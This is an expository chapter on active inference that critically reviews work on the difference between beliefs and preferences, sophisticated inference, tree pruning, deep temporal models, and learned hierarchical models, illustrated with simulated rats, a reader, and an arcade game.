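The thermostat from the PID derivation has this problem because its forecast that the room will return to 23 °C is also its goal. If it forecast that the room would stay cold, it would not heat the room. When we removed the forecast, the controller stopped acting.

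Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, raises a related difficulty for the wider family of theories in which the brain works by reducing prediction errors. In the standard form of these theories, each stage passes forward only the error, which makes the coding efficient. If the burrowing animal correctly predicts that it will be hungry, there is no error to pass on. The same is true if it correctly predicts that it will be full, yet it should look for food only when it is hungry.

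In the two-level model from earlier, the upper level could still infer that the animal was hungry by combining its own prediction with the absence of an error. But the model provides no reason to treat accurately predicted hunger as something to change.

One response is to make some predictions resist correction. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, find promise in the idea that the brain gives certain predictions priority over others. If an animal always predicts that it is full, hunger will always produce an error, and the animal will eat. This mechanism works, but it does not explain why fullness has priority and hunger does not. Calling the prediction "optimistic" does not help, because a prediction is optimistic only in relation to what someone wants. A prediction that persists however often it fails, and guides action until it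 comes true, functions as a desire.

Defenders of active inference have a better reply for models of decisions. They concede that models of movement may contain no separate desires, since a reflex can make a predicted posture come true without them. A decision model represents desires in C, which is formally distinct from the agent's beliefs about states. The agent desires the outcomes that C favours, and steeper preferences mean stronger desires. A rat may forecast food with probability 0.05 while C gives food a probability of 0.87, so it wants food without expecting it. The forecast and the preference also contribute separately to $G$, so changing either one alone can change what the rat does.

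This answers the objection but requires giving up the more ambitious claim that there are only predictions. C has the mathematical form of a prediction, but the agent does not use it to forecast anything.

### Different rules for learning

Beliefs and preferences differ most clearly in how an agent should learn them. If the rat predicts food and finds an empty arm, it can learn from that observation what it should have predicted, but no observation can show what it should have wanted. The animal in the poor field went wrong because it applied the learning rule for beliefs to its preferences, and so learned to want whatever usually happened.

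In *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes makes a similar argument about actions. He says that changing predictions to fit the world is supervised learning, because each failure reveals the correct answer, while changing the world to fit predictions is reinforcement learning, because a failure doesn't reveal the correct answer, so the two need different algorithms. He acknowledges that one part of some reinforcement learning systems, the "critic", learns to predict reward from its errors. But he locates the human brain's critic mainly around the striatum and its model of the world around the cortex, so he would still treat them as separate systems.

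The argument is strongest for agents that learn actions by trial and error. An active inference agent that plans can learn A and B from its observations, then calculate which action to take without having tried it. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* replaces reinforcing responses with learning which stimuli go together. The agent then acts to fulfil the resulting predictions. Byrnes's conclusion is therefore too strong for planners, which may not need a second learning algorithm for actions. But they still need to search through possible actions and score them, which is different from correcting a prediction, and they need preferences, which this kind of learning does not supply.

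Byrnes also imagines a lizard that moves to warm places when it is cold and to cool places when it is hot. One can say that the lizard's reward depends on the temperature around it, or that it "predicts" a constant body temperature and acts to bring it about. He finds the first description clearer. Since the exponential formula converts rewards into preferences, the second explains the lizard's movements no better than the first unless the lizard also gives up some comfort for information.

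Active inference therefore unifies beliefs and preferences less fully than the slogan "value is evidence" suggests. Both can be probability distributions, and the same inference algorithms can work with both. This lets an agent compare looking at the cue with getting food on a single scale. But it does not show that wanting is just a form of expecting, and the scale depends on $\beta$, which sets how much food the agent would give up for a look at the cue.

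## Planning over long horizons with search and with levels of time

The simulated rat with two moves could compare all ten of its action sequences. Longer plans make this impractical. With four possible actions at each of 15 steps, an agent has 4<sup>15</sup>, or about 1.07 billion, sequences to score. A computer that scored a million sequences per second would need 18 minutes for 15 steps and almost 13 days for 20.

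Researchers have tried two ways to plan over long horizons, and an agent can use both. One is to search a tree of possible futures and ignore the unlikely branches. The other is to divide the plan between levels, so that one decision at the upper level covers many steps at the lower one.

### Planning for what the agent will see

A rat that compares fixed sequences of moves cannot plan to react to what it will see, and faster computers would not change that. This was the problem at the door to the red and blue rooms, and it arises again in the maze. When the rat scored one move at a time, visiting the cue and entering a food arm blind tied at 1.45. If it scores two moves, the first move of "cue, then left" still scores 1.45. To score the second, the standard method projects the rat's present beliefs forward without the cue's answer. It therefore still treats the food as equally likely to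 be on either side, and the left arm scores another 1.45, for a total of 2.90. Entering the left arm and staying there also scores 1.45 twice, so the plans tie again.

Both totals count the same information twice, because a rat that has learned where the food is cannot learn it again. Counting it once would raise both totals to 3.59, so they would still tie. The underlying problem is that "cue, then left" sends the rat left even if the cue points right.

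*Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) removes this fault by scoring actions recursively. The rat imagines an action, each observation that could follow, and the belief it would hold after each one. It then scores the next action from each imagined belief, and repeats this until it reaches its planning horizon.

If the rat imagines going to the cue, it knows that it will learn which side the food is on. It can then enter the correct arm, which scores 0.14, for a total of 1.45 + 0.14 = 1.59. If it imagines entering an arm blind, it cannot leave, and the arm has food half the time (0.14) and is empty the other half (4.14). The average is 2.14, which brings the total to 3.59.

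| First of two moves | Best fixed sequence | Recursive search |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the cue | 2.90 | 1.59 |
| Enter an arm blind | 2.90 | 3.59 |
| Stay at the centre | 3.59 | 3.59 |

The result depends on the arms being traps. If the rat could leave an empty arm, it could correct a wrong guess with its second move, and guessing would also score 1.59.

In general, let $b_t$ be the agent's belief at time $t$ and $g(b_t,u_t)$ the one-step expected free energy of an action. The recursive score is

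$$G(b_t,u_t) = \underbrace{g(b_t,u_t)}_{\text{next step}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o_{t+1}\mid b_t,u_t)}\,\mathbb{E}_{Q(u_{t+1}\mid b_{t+1})}\left[G(b_{t+1},u_{t+1})\right]}_{\text{everything after it}}$$

where $b_{t+1}$ is the belief the agent would hold after observing $o_{t+1}$. This has the form of the Bellman equation, with beliefs in place of states. The second average is over the agent's own next actions, weighted by their softmax probabilities. The table assumes that the rat always takes the best second move. At a precision of 1 it would expect to enter the correct arm only 78% of the time, which raises the score of the cue from 1.59 to 2.07. The cue is still the best first move.

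In economics, "sophistication" means having beliefs about beliefs, usually an opponent's. Here the agent has beliefs about its own future beliefs. The recursive scheme also treats the agent's past actions as known, so the simulated rat no longer has to infer which path it took. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) extends the tree to cooperation, with branches that alternate between one agent's actions and another's.

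As we saw earlier, a rat that cares only about food also goes to the cue if it plans to use the answer. Without epistemic value, the cue scores 2.29 and a blind arm 4.29, so the gap is still 2. Friston and colleagues describe a similar game as designed to confound agents that follow Bayesian decision theory, on the grounds that every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff. This holds only for fixed sequences. A decision theorist would also consider the plan "go to the cue, then wherever it points", which has a higher expected payoff.

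They acknowledge that planning over beliefs is older than active inference. When the agent always takes the best action, their method becomes Bayes-adaptive planning from reinforcement learning, except that it minimises $G$ instead of maximising an arbitrary reward.

### Cutting the tree down

Recursive search at first increases the number of paths to consider, because it branches on observations as well as actions. If each of four actions can lead to either of two observations, 15 steps give 8<sup>15</sup>, or about 35 trillion, paths. *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) finds that sophisticated inference scales worse than its predecessor even for fairly short plans.

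Friston and colleagues therefore stop following a branch when the probability of its action or observation falls below a threshold, which they set to 1/16. For a rat that has seen the cue point left, the softmax at a precision of 1 gives the left arm a probability of 0.78, the right arm 0.01, and the cue and the centre about 0.10 each. A longer search would drop the right arm and continue with the other three.

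This pruning saves a lot of computation, but it can discard the best plan. Suppose a cold draught adds $c$ to the score of visiting the cue. Knowing the food's side improves the score of the second move by 2, so the visit is worth making while $c$ is below 2. However, the agent decides whether to search a branch using only its one-step score. With a precision of 4, the probability of visiting the cue falls below 1/16 once $c$ passes 0.50, so the agent never considers the best plan when $c$ is between 0.50 and 2. With a precision of 1, the cue stays in the tree until $c$ reaches 1.79. Higher precision therefore makes the agent more likely to overlook a plan that starts badly.

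Dynamic programming avoids the tree by working backwards from preferred states and storing a score for each state, action and time step. A maze with 64 squares, five actions and 15 steps needs 4,800 stored scores, compared with about 30.5 billion action sequences. *On efficient computation in active inference* uses this method to let preferences about later states influence earlier decisions without a forward search. The table of scores stays small only if there are few states and the agent knows which one it is in. If the agent is uncertain about its state, the score depends on its belief, and there are infinitely many possible beliefs. *Branching Time Active Inference* (2021) connects tree search with dynamic programming, since in both an action's score is its immediate score plus the expected score of what follows.

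A third option is Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures, mostly the promising ones. It still has to estimate what lies beyond the point where it stops. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) uses $G$ for that estimate. The paper also reports that an earlier combination of active inference with Monte Carlo tree search achieved the best results then known on RockSample, the rock-collecting task from the experiments on epistemic priors.

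### Simulated rats that look further ahead

Friston and colleagues tested recursive search by comparing a rat that searched two moves ahead with one that looked only one move ahead. Each rat had 32 trials of two moves. The cue was right 95% of the time, and after the first few trials the food was always on the left. Looking further ahead delayed the switch from visiting the cue to going straight to the food. The two-move rat kept visiting the cue until trial 16, while the one-move rat began to go straight to the food at trial 10.

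The advantage of planning two moves ahead appeared when the cue was slightly unpleasant. The rat that planned two moves ahead visited the cue anyway and switched to the food at trial 12, while the rat that planned only one stayed at the centre for all 32 trials and learned nothing.

In this comparison, the successful rat differed both in looking further ahead and in planning to react to what it saw. Testing a rat that scored fixed two-move sequences would have separated the effects of these two differences. Another rat, without epistemic value, sometimes stayed at the centre, but it too looked only one move ahead. By the scores above, searching a second move ahead would have given it a reason to visit the cue.

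Their next maze was a grid of 64 squares, some of which gave a mild shock. The rat knew where the shocks were and preferred squares near the centre. When it searched one or three moves ahead, it stopped beside a barrier close to the target, because every short detour looked worse than staying put. When it searched four moves ahead, it took the shortest route, eight moves long, although parts of that route led away from the centre.

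Four moves with five possible actions each give only 625 sequences, so this search took little computation. But the necessary depth depends on the longest detour in the maze, which a rat in a new maze does not know. A barrier that required a detour of 15 moves would bring back the original problem.

Friston and colleagues also removed the rat's knowledge of the shocks and its preference for the centre. In 64 moves it visited nearly every square, because squares lost their novelty once the rat had been there. A rat that placed no value on information returned to its first square and stayed, which is reasonable if it wants only to avoid shocks. The simulation therefore shows that curiosity can drive exploration without any goal. When the preference for the centre was restored, the curious rat needed four visits of eight moves each to learn enough to take the shortest route.

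### Reacting without a tree

Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, ask whether the benefit of sophisticated inference comes from the tree search or from letting later actions depend on what happens first. Control engineers call a plan "closed-loop" if its later actions depend on earlier outcomes. A fixed sequence of actions is "open-loop", even if the agent replans after every real observation.

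Their test environment has five positions in a ring, two of which could hold the goal. A dial from 0 to 4 sets how reliable the agent's moves are. At 4 every move works, and at 0 every move drops the agent into a safe exit, worth 0.33, that it cannot leave. With the dial at 4, finishing at the goal is worth 1 and finishing elsewhere in the ring is worth −1. A cue reveals where the goal is, but the agent then reappears at a random position. The right moves depend on where it reappears, so they can't be fixed in advance.

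Six agents each played 100 episodes, looking three steps ahead and replanning at every step. The last column of the table shows how often they reached the correct goal with the dial at 4.

| Agent | Values information | Later actions can depend on later states | Visited the cue | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy with preferences only | No | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| The same, with the planning correction | No | Yes | 0% | 44% |
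| Free energy with epistemic priors | Yes | Yes | 100% | 98% |
| The same, with actions cut off from states | Yes | No | 100% | 1% |
| Fixed sequences scored by $G$ | Yes | No | 55% | 12% |
| Sophisticated inference | Yes | Yes | 100% | 95% |

The agent with epistemic priors does not search a tree. It uses gradient descent to find one joint belief about future states and actions, and the plan is the part of that belief that links each action to the state before it. It scores 98%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 95% of sophisticated inference. When Nuijten and de Vries removed the link between actions and states, the agent still visited the cue every time but almost never used it well. It replanned after seeing the cue, so the damage must have come from its earlier choices. For example, keeping the dial high is worthwhile only for an agent that expects to be able to steer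 later.

These results are good evidence that reacting matters more than the tree, but weaker evidence that an agent has to value information. The formula for the first three agents lets every later action depend on the goal's location, even if the agent hasn't visited the cue. A planner that expects to know the location anyway has no reason to visit the cue, which probably explains why the second agent went ahead without it and found the goal about half the time. An agent that sought only reward, but expected to know only what its observations would tell it, would value using the cue at about 1 and the exit at 0.33, so it would use the cue.

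Nuijten and de Vries leave open whether their method is faster than tree search. The environment is also tiny, and the horizon is only three steps. For plans of 15 steps or more, an agent needs a way to consider fewer decisions.

### One step above, many steps below

A deep temporal model is a hierarchical model in which one step at the upper level spans a sequence of steps at the level below. It lets an agent plan much as people plan a journey, by choosing a train first and leaving the walk to the platform for later.

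In the two-level model of the burrowing animal, the upper belief supplied a set-point. In *Deep temporal models and active inference*, an upper state supplies the conditions for an entire episode below. One cycle works as follows:

1. The upper level chooses an action and predicts its next state.
2. That state determines D, the probabilities of the lower level's initial states. It can also determine C, the lower level's preferences.
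3. The lower level perceives, plans and acts through its own sequence of steps while the upper level waits.
4. When the sequence ends, the lower level's conclusions pass upwards and serve as an observation.
5. The upper level updates its belief and moves on by one step.

The array D therefore connects the levels in the same way that A connects states to observations.

Drawing the model as a graph shows how the upper level can treat a whole episode as one observation. *A Factor Graph Description of Deep Temporal Active Inference* (de Vries and Friston, 2017) uses a node for each factor of the probability distribution and a line for each variable. An algorithm can draw a box around part of the graph, sum over every variable inside, and pass on a single message about the variable that crosses the edge of the box. The lower level's episode can go inside such a box. In one of the paper's examples,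 seven variables form a chain of small factors. If each had ten possible values, finding the probabilities for one of them directly would take ten million terms, while passing messages would take 3,000. Message passing is exact if the graph has no loops, and otherwise usually a good approximation.

Passing messages reduces the computation needed to predict what a plan would lead to, and the levels reduce the number of plans to evaluate. Suppose the burrowing animal divides its 15 steps into three chunks of five, and at the start of each chunk chooses one of four subgoals, such as the pond or the seed store. The upper level has 4<sup>3</sup> = 64 sequences of subgoals. For each chunk, the lower level has 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 sequences of steps. Planning then takes 64 + 3 × 1,024 = 3,136 evaluations instead of 1.07 billion.

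This count assumes that the upper level already has a rough estimate of how hard it is to get from each subgoal to the next. Without these estimates, the lower level would have to plan for four pairs of start and subgoal in the first chunk and sixteen in each of the others. That would bring the total to 36,928 evaluations, still about 29,000 times fewer than for the full list. Adding more levels makes the reduction larger. A plan of 27 steps has about 18 quadrillion possible sequences, but three levels of three steps each need only 832 evaluations.

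An agent can also search a tree within each level. If every action has two possible observations, searching this way reduces the number of paths from the earlier 35 trillion to 98,816.

### When chunks miss the best plan

The hierarchical planner considers only plans that aim for a subgoal at the end of each chunk. If the best route to the meadow follows a stream and passes none of the four landmarks after five or ten steps, the animal will never evaluate it. More landmarks would help but would also increase the computation. With 16 subgoals, the upper level alone would have 4,096 sequences to evaluate.

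A plan can also fail because the levels exchange too little information. Suppose the quickest way to the pond is to swim, but a wet animal gets dangerously cold on the way home. The lower level chooses the best way to complete its own chunk, so the animal swims. The upper level could prevent this only if its states distinguished "at the pond and wet" from "at the pond and dry". An upper state has to record everything about one chunk that will matter in later ones, but it saves computation only because it omits most details.

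Timing also causes a problem. If the animal sees a predator on the second step of a chunk, the upper level receives no information about it until the fifth. The lower level can avoid this delay by ending its sequence early. *Deep temporal models and active inference* does this when the lower level has almost no uncertainty left about the states that matter to the upper level, which suits a reader who has recognised a word. An animal that has seen a predator needs a different rule, because it has just become less certain about what will happen.

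The choice of chunks therefore limits how good the plans can be. We chose the landmarks in these examples, as a modeller normally would. How an agent could learn its own levels is a separate question.

### A simulated reader

The main demonstration of the deep temporal model is a reader who decides whether a four-word sentence is happy or sad. The "letters" are pictures of a bird, a cat and seeds, and each word is a square with pictures in two of its four quadrants. A bird beside a cat means "flee", a bird beside seeds means "feed", and a bird diagonally opposite seeds means "wait". There are six possible sentences, and the happy ones have "feed" or "wait" in their last two words.

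| | Upper level | Lower level |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | The sentence, the position in it, and the reader's decision | The word, the quadrant in view, and whether the word is flipped left to right or top to bottom |
| Actions | Go to the next word, or declare "happy" or "sad" | Look at one of the four quadrants |
| Observations from outside | Position of the head, and whether a declared answer was right | The picture in view, and the position of the eyes |

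The flips represent variations that don't change a word's meaning. Flipping a word from top to bottom is like switching between lower and upper case, and the reader expects lower case.

*Deep temporal models and active inference* describes in detail a simulation in which the sentence is "flee, wait, feed, wait". The simulated reader sees a cat in the first quadrant of the first word and immediately identifies the word as "flee", because no other word contains a cat. The first quadrant of the second word is empty, so she looks at the opposite corner, which is also empty. The word must be "wait", because "flee" and "feed" each have two pictures side by side, which would put a picture in one of any two opposite corners. She needs two looks for each of the remaining words, then correctly reports that the sentence is happy.

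She has looked at only seven of the sixteen quadrants, but she is certain that the first word has a bird in a quadrant she never looked at. She is also sure of the second word, but not of where its pictures are, because she cannot tell whether it is flipped. Identifying a word and identifying its letters are separate inferences in this model.

Beliefs about the sentence, at the upper level, help the reader identify words at the lower level. All six sentences begin with "flee" or "wait", so the reader never considers "feed" as the first word. Evidence also accumulates for longer at the upper level, because the belief about the word starts afresh with each new word while the belief about the sentence persists and becomes more precise.

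However, the simulation is a weak test of long-range planning. At both levels, the reader's possible plans differ only in the next move. She needs the hierarchy to infer a slow cause from fast observations, but she never compares courses of action several steps long. The calculation with 3,136 evaluations shows how much computation a hierarchy could save, but this simulation does not use that saving. The modellers also wrote the six sentences into the model. They note that real language would need grammatical rules, which can generate an unlimited number of sentences.

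### Simulated brain responses

The same simulation predicts electrical activity in the brain. The modellers treat the reader's changing beliefs as changes in neuronal firing, and assume that each iteration of the algorithm takes 16 milliseconds. Each look is allowed sixteen iterations, so it lasts about a quarter of a second, which is roughly the time between people's eye movements.

They kept the pictures and eye movements the same and changed what the reader expected. First they reversed her expectation about upper and lower case for the last word only. Her beliefs about the word took slightly longer to settle, and the difference between the surprised and unsurprised responses peaked at about 170 milliseconds. This resembles the mismatch negativity, a response that scalp electrodes record when, for example, one tone in a series has the wrong pitch.

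Next, the modellers made the whole sentence surprising by dividing its prior probability by eight. The difference now lasted longer and resembled the P300, a later wave that follows events unexpected in their context. An unexpected detail thus produced an early response and an unexpected context produced a late one, as in recordings from real people. When the modellers combined the two surprises, the interaction between them appeared mainly in the early responses of the lower level.

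One mechanism produces both patterns, which counts in the model's favour. But the modellers compared the curves with published recordings by eye, without fitting them to data or testing a rival model. The timing also depends on the assumed length of an iteration. If an iteration took 10 milliseconds, the first difference would peak at about 106 milliseconds instead of 170.

They go further and claim "a definitive answer" to the debate over whether the mismatch negativity comes from the same neurons as an earlier wave called the N1. In the simulation it does, because the same simulated neurons produce every response. This shows that a single source would be enough to produce both, but a brain with two sources could produce similar recordings, so the debate has to be settled by studying real brains.

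### Preferences at the top

The simulated reader's only preference is to avoid a wrong answer. A wrong answer has a log preference of −4, and every other outcome has 0. This preference belongs to the upper level. The lower level has no preferences among pictures, so the eyes move only to reduce uncertainty about the word.

Earlier, a rat with flat preferences explored until it had nothing left to learn and then had no basis for choosing an action. In a hierarchy, this is a convenient point for the lower level to stop. Once the lower level is nearly certain of the word being read, the next action can be selected at the upper level. For instance, if the lower level stops when its uncertainty falls below 1/64 of a nat, a reader choosing between two words would have to be about 99.8% sure before moving on.

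The strength of the upper preference determines how much she reads. Declaring an answer also brings information, because the feedback reveals whether the sentence is happy. If she thinks both answers are equally likely, the feedback provides 0.69 nats of information. With a log preference of −4 for an error, a guess lowers expected pragmatic value by 2, so she is better off reading on. If the log preference were −1, a guess would lower pragmatic value by only 0.5, and she might guess just to hear the answer.

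Other tasks need goals at the lower level as well. An animal walking to the pond has to prefer being at the pond, or its steps would have no direction. In a deep temporal model, the lower level can receive that preference from the upper level through C, and lose it when the upper state changes. A thirsty animal and a hungry one can then use the same lower-level knowledge of paths to reach different destinations.

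Lower levels with fixed preferences could defeat the upper level's plan. Suppose the upper level gives reaching water a log preference of 4, while the lower level gives each step in the open a log preference of −1, and the pond is five steps away. The steps add up to −5, which outweighs the 4 for water, so the animal stays at home and thirsty. The danger of exposure may be real, but a fixed preference against it in the lower level prevents the animal from accepting more risk as it gets thirstier. If the upper level sets both preferences, it can change the balance between them.

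An upper level can control curiosity in the same way, because an agent explores more when its preferences are flatter. An upper state for "unfamiliar place" could flatten the preferences below it, and one for "food is scarce" could make them steeper. This might keep the weakly motivated rat from watching coin tosses instead of eating, but the upper level would need good evidence about which situation the agent was in.

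### From levels in the model to the brain and the body

*Deep temporal models and active inference* also suggests where the brain might carry out these computations. Loops of connections run from the cortex through the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and back. The paper proposes that the loop through the putamen evaluates movements, the loop through the caudate evaluates plans of intermediate length, and the loop through the ventral striatum evaluates the most general, motivational plans.

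Anatomists had already described these loops, and the model adds an account of what passes through them. One simulated result fits recordings fairly well. The upper level's beliefs hold steady while the lower level gathers information, much as some prefrontal neurons keep firing in the delay before an eye movement. The proposal remains speculative, and its authors admit to "some poetic license" in assigning computations to particular layers of cells. The steady activity also results partly from making each level wait while the other works, which they did for computational simplicity. They suggest comparing this scheme with one in which both levels update together.

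At the bottom of the hierarchy, discrete steps have to become continuous movement. Each of the reader's states includes a direction of gaze, which predicts the signals from eye-position sensors. In the account of movement described earlier, such a prediction is enough to trigger a reflex, so the lowest discrete level could give the eye muscles a set-point, and feedback through the reflex would move the eyes there. The reading simulation leaves out this stage and moves the eyes in single jumps.

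The same arrangement would help with the heater that breaks down tonight unless the controller switches it off for twenty minutes. A controller that turned the heater on or off every second would have 2<sup>3,600</sup> possible sequences for the next hour, whereas a planner that chose "off" or "23 °C" for each twenty-minute block would have eight. The planner could predict the temperature and the risk of a breakdown for each sequence, while an ordinary thermostat switched the heater from second to second to follow the chosen settings. Its predictions would be accurate only if its model captured how the room responds to each setting. If the model predicted that the room would reach 23 °C at once when that took an hour, the planner would underestimate how cold the rest of the evening would be after a block without heating.

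## How an agent acquires a hierarchical model

A modeller chose the heater's twenty-minute blocks, the animal's landmarks and the six sentences that the simulated reader knew. An agent that had to find its own levels would need a criterion for adding a level and a procedure for building it. Model evidence, the probability that a model assigns to the observations, is a good criterion, but the procedures that researchers have tested follow it only loosely.

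### When a second level is worth having

Suppose the burrowing animal hears a bird that repeats a 24-note song using four pitches. The song is made of two four-note phrases, X and Y, in the order XXYXYY. A flat model stores the 24 notes one by one, while a two-level model stores the notes of each phrase at the lower level and the order of the phrases at the upper level.

To calculate the evidence, let every way of filling in a model be equally probable before the animal hears anything. The flat model has 4<sup>24</sup> possible versions and only one of them produces the song, so the song has a surprise of 24 ln 4, or 33.3 nats. The two-level model has 4<sup>8</sup> possible pairs of phrases and 2<sup>6</sup> possible orders. Two of these versions produce the song, because swapping the names X and Y makes no difference. The surprise is therefore

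$$\ln\frac{4^8 \times 2^6}{2} = 14.6$$

The table adds two other models for comparison.

| Model | Surprise of one hearing | Surprise of ten hearings |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses every note | 33.3 | 332.7 |
| Flat list of 24 notes | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Two levels, phrases in the right places | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| Two levels, phrases starting one note late | 27.3 | 27.3 |

The flat list and the two-level models all predict the song perfectly from the second hearing on, so the evidence favours the two-level models, which are less complex. In the last row, the animal starts each block at the second note of a phrase, so the block joins the end of that phrase to the start of the next. If X and Y differ at every position, the animal needs four different blocks instead of two.

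An extra level does not always help. If all six phrases were different, the two-level model would have to store six phrases as well as their order. The surprise would be 37.4, and the flat list would be the better model.

An animal can use the evidence to rank models, but it needs some other way to generate them. There are more than eight million ways to divide 24 notes into phrases, even before the animal considers adding a third level to the hierarchy.

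### Growing and pruning

*From pixels to planning* (Friston, Heins and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to narrow the search. An agent can start with too large a model and remove parts, or start with almost nothing and add parts as it needs them.

The method for removing parts is Bayesian model reduction. Its inputs are the agent's counts of what it has observed and a proposal for a smaller model, and its output is the resulting change in log evidence. Let $a$ be the counts that the full model started with, $\tilde a$ its counts after learning, and $a'$ the starting counts of the smaller model. Then

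$$\ln p(o \mid a') - \ln p(o \mid a) = \ln B(\tilde a + a' - a) - \ln B(a') - \ln B(\tilde a) + \ln B(a)$$

where $B$ is the beta function, which normalises a distribution over unknown probabilities. The advantage of this formula is that the agent doesn't have to go back to the original observations or fit the smaller model separately.

Suppose a pause has followed the song eight times and an alarm call never has. The full model started with a count of one for each outcome, so its counts are now 9 and 1, and it gave these eight observations a probability of 1/9. A smaller model that excludes alarm calls gives them a probability of 1, so removing alarm calls raises the log evidence by 2.20. But a single alarm call would have ruled out the smaller model, so an agent that prunes after little experience may remove a possibility it needs.

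An agent grows its model by adding a new hidden state when its existing states do not explain an observation. Friston and colleagues compare the models with and without the new state by adding the difference in their log evidence to the difference in their expected free energy. The difference in expected free energy favours states that are informative about observations, and also models that predict outcomes the agent prefers.

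This lets preferences influence what the agent believes. Friston and colleagues apply the same rule to ordinary learning, where the agent decides whether to record each observation. Zaghw, Pashea and colleagues (2026) point out in *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference* that the rule can reject a valid update because the outcome is unwelcome. An animal that followed it might not record that predators visit the pond. Evidence alone would never justify this omission, and the animal would be safer if its preferences affected only its choice of actions.

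### Renormalising models

In physics, renormalisation replaces a detailed description of a system with a coarser one that keeps the properties of interest. Renormalising generative models do this repeatedly, in space and time. The input is a sequence of observations, such as the pixels of a film, and the fast version of the method builds a hierarchy as follows:

1. It groups observations that carry information about one another. For images, these can simply be neighbouring pixels.
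2. It gives each distinct pattern in a group a label, which becomes a hidden state. If two pixels show (0,0), (0,1), (0,1) and (1,1) in turn, the states are 1, 2, 2 and 3.
3. It counts which state follows which. If a state has had several successors, each transition gets its own label, called a path.
4. It samples the states and paths at regular intervals, for example at every second step, and treats them as the observations for the next level. It repeats the process until only one group is left.

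In the resulting model, a state at the top determines the initial states and paths of the groups below it, and so on down to the pixels. Each group has only one parent, so the tables connecting the levels stay small.

In their 2024 paper, Friston and colleagues demonstrated the method on handwritten digits, short films, birdsong, music and simple arcade games. They chose not to benchmark it because they aimed to maximise model evidence rather than accuracy. They also called it "self-evident" that their methods generally need less data than existing machine learning. That may be true, but establishing it requires a comparison on the same data.

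Two years later, there was still no such comparison. Zaghw and colleagues translated the original code into Python and reproduced three of its demonstrations, including a drone tracking a moving object and a game similar to Pong. Their version matched the original on every routine they checked. They note that this shows the translation is faithful but doesn't show that the method works well, and they leave benchmarking against other methods as a next step.

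In their reconstruction, the fast routine builds a hierarchy directly from patterns in the data, without comparing the model evidence for alternative hierarchies. It also passes each group's state and path upwards as definite labels, without probabilities, so the upper level gets no information about the lower level's uncertainty.

If the routine combined notes in pairs, it would turn the bird's 24 notes into 12 pairs and then six phrases, as in the two-level model. If it started one note late, it would instead build the more complex model with four blocks. The evidence distinguishes these models, but the routine never compares them.

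### A model built around goals

In *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025) use renormalisation to build an agent that plays a small arcade game. A ball bounces around a screen of 12 by 9 pixels, and the player moves a paddle to hit it towards rows of targets. Only the central targets give a reward. The player loses points for missing the ball or being hit by a falling bomb.

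The method grows and prunes the model until it contains an attracting set, which is a set of states to which the agent can keep returning. Here the set has to include many goal states, meaning top-level states that include a reward. The inputs are the pixels, signals for reward and punishment, and the position of the paddle, which together make up 111 channels. There are three phases:

1. The program watches 10,000 frames of random play and groups the channels by how much information they share. This produced a model with two levels.
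2. It keeps the groups but fills in the states and transitions afresh, using 100-frame games in which random play earned a reward. After each game, it removes punished states and any state more than 32 transitions from a goal. It stops when 64 goal states can all be reached from one another, and then removes dead ends.
3. The agent plays for itself. It searches backwards from the goal states for the shortest route, and adds any new transitions that fit the set.

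The second phase took about 170 games and left 986 top-level states, whereas the game allows 258,552 transitions. The agent then played 50 games of 200 frames each and earned the maximum of 11 rewards in every game, without a loss.

This is impressive for about 27,000 frames of training, though that total excludes any random games without a reward. Friston and colleagues give theoretical reasons to expect more efficient learning than in reinforcement learning, but they did not test a reinforcement learning agent on the game. The result also depended on when training stopped. When they ended the second phase at 32 goal states instead of 64, the agent began to miss the ball after about 200 frames. They acknowledge that finding a suitable amount of training requires trying different schedules.

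Friston and colleagues also acknowledge that the program has to see every transition it will need. It has no concept of distance or motion, so it can't apply what it learns from the ball crossing one part of the screen to another part. The method assumes that good behaviour is cyclical, and they think it would probably never learn chess, because a game ends at checkmate.

Each top-level state covers two time steps, so the learned model contained two separate versions of its cycle through the goals, with no route between them. The song that starts one note late causes a similar problem, because the model treats the same events as different when it divides them at different times.

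### Levels from expected future visits

A method from 2026 groups places by how easily an agent gets from one to another. Rangarajan and Rao (2026), in *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations*, borrow the successor representation from reinforcement learning. It is a table $M$ of expected future visits, in which later visits count for less:

$$M = I + \delta T + \delta^2T^2 + \dots = (I - \delta T)^{-1}$$

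Here $T$ contains the probabilities of moving between states under random exploration, $I$ is the identity matrix (which counts the present state as a visit), and $\delta$ is the discount factor.

Suppose an animal wanders at random between two rooms and goes through the door on one step in ten. With $\delta = 0.9$, the expected visits add up to 10, of which 6.8 are to places in its current room and 3.2 to places in the other. Places in the same room therefore have similar rows in $M$, and a clustering algorithm can find the rooms without any information about where the walls are.

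The agent explores at random, learns $M$, and clusters the places into regions. The designer chooses the number of regions. Whenever the agent crosses from one region into another, it records the crossing point and works out a route there from every place in the first region. Each set of routes becomes a single action at the upper level. The agent can then plan on a small map of regions and crossings.

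Rangarajan and Rao compared this agent with a flat one, which used the successor representation but had no regions. In a winding 9-by-9 maze, they also tested Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. The hierarchical agent reached the goal consistently after about 750 training episodes. The flat agent needed about ten times as many, and Q-learning fell between the two.

The table shows results from three larger mazes in a physics simulator, where the agent pushed a ball to several goals in turn.

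| Maze | Goals reached, two levels | Goals reached, flat |
|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Medium | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Large | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

In the U-shaped maze, the hierarchical agent needed four planning steps to reach a goal and the flat agent needed 135. The comparison overstates the saving because it excludes the work of finding the routes between regions beforehand, but the hierarchical agent can reuse those routes when the goal moves. The flat agent's failures in the larger mazes are more important than the difference in planning steps.

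These experiments show that learned levels help with navigation, but they provide little evidence about active inference. When the agent can see where it is, it has no information to gain about its position, and the expected free energy in this method reduces to reward. The comparison also lacks the most relevant baseline, a hierarchical reinforcement learning agent. Such agents have existed for decades, and Rangarajan and Rao cite work on them.

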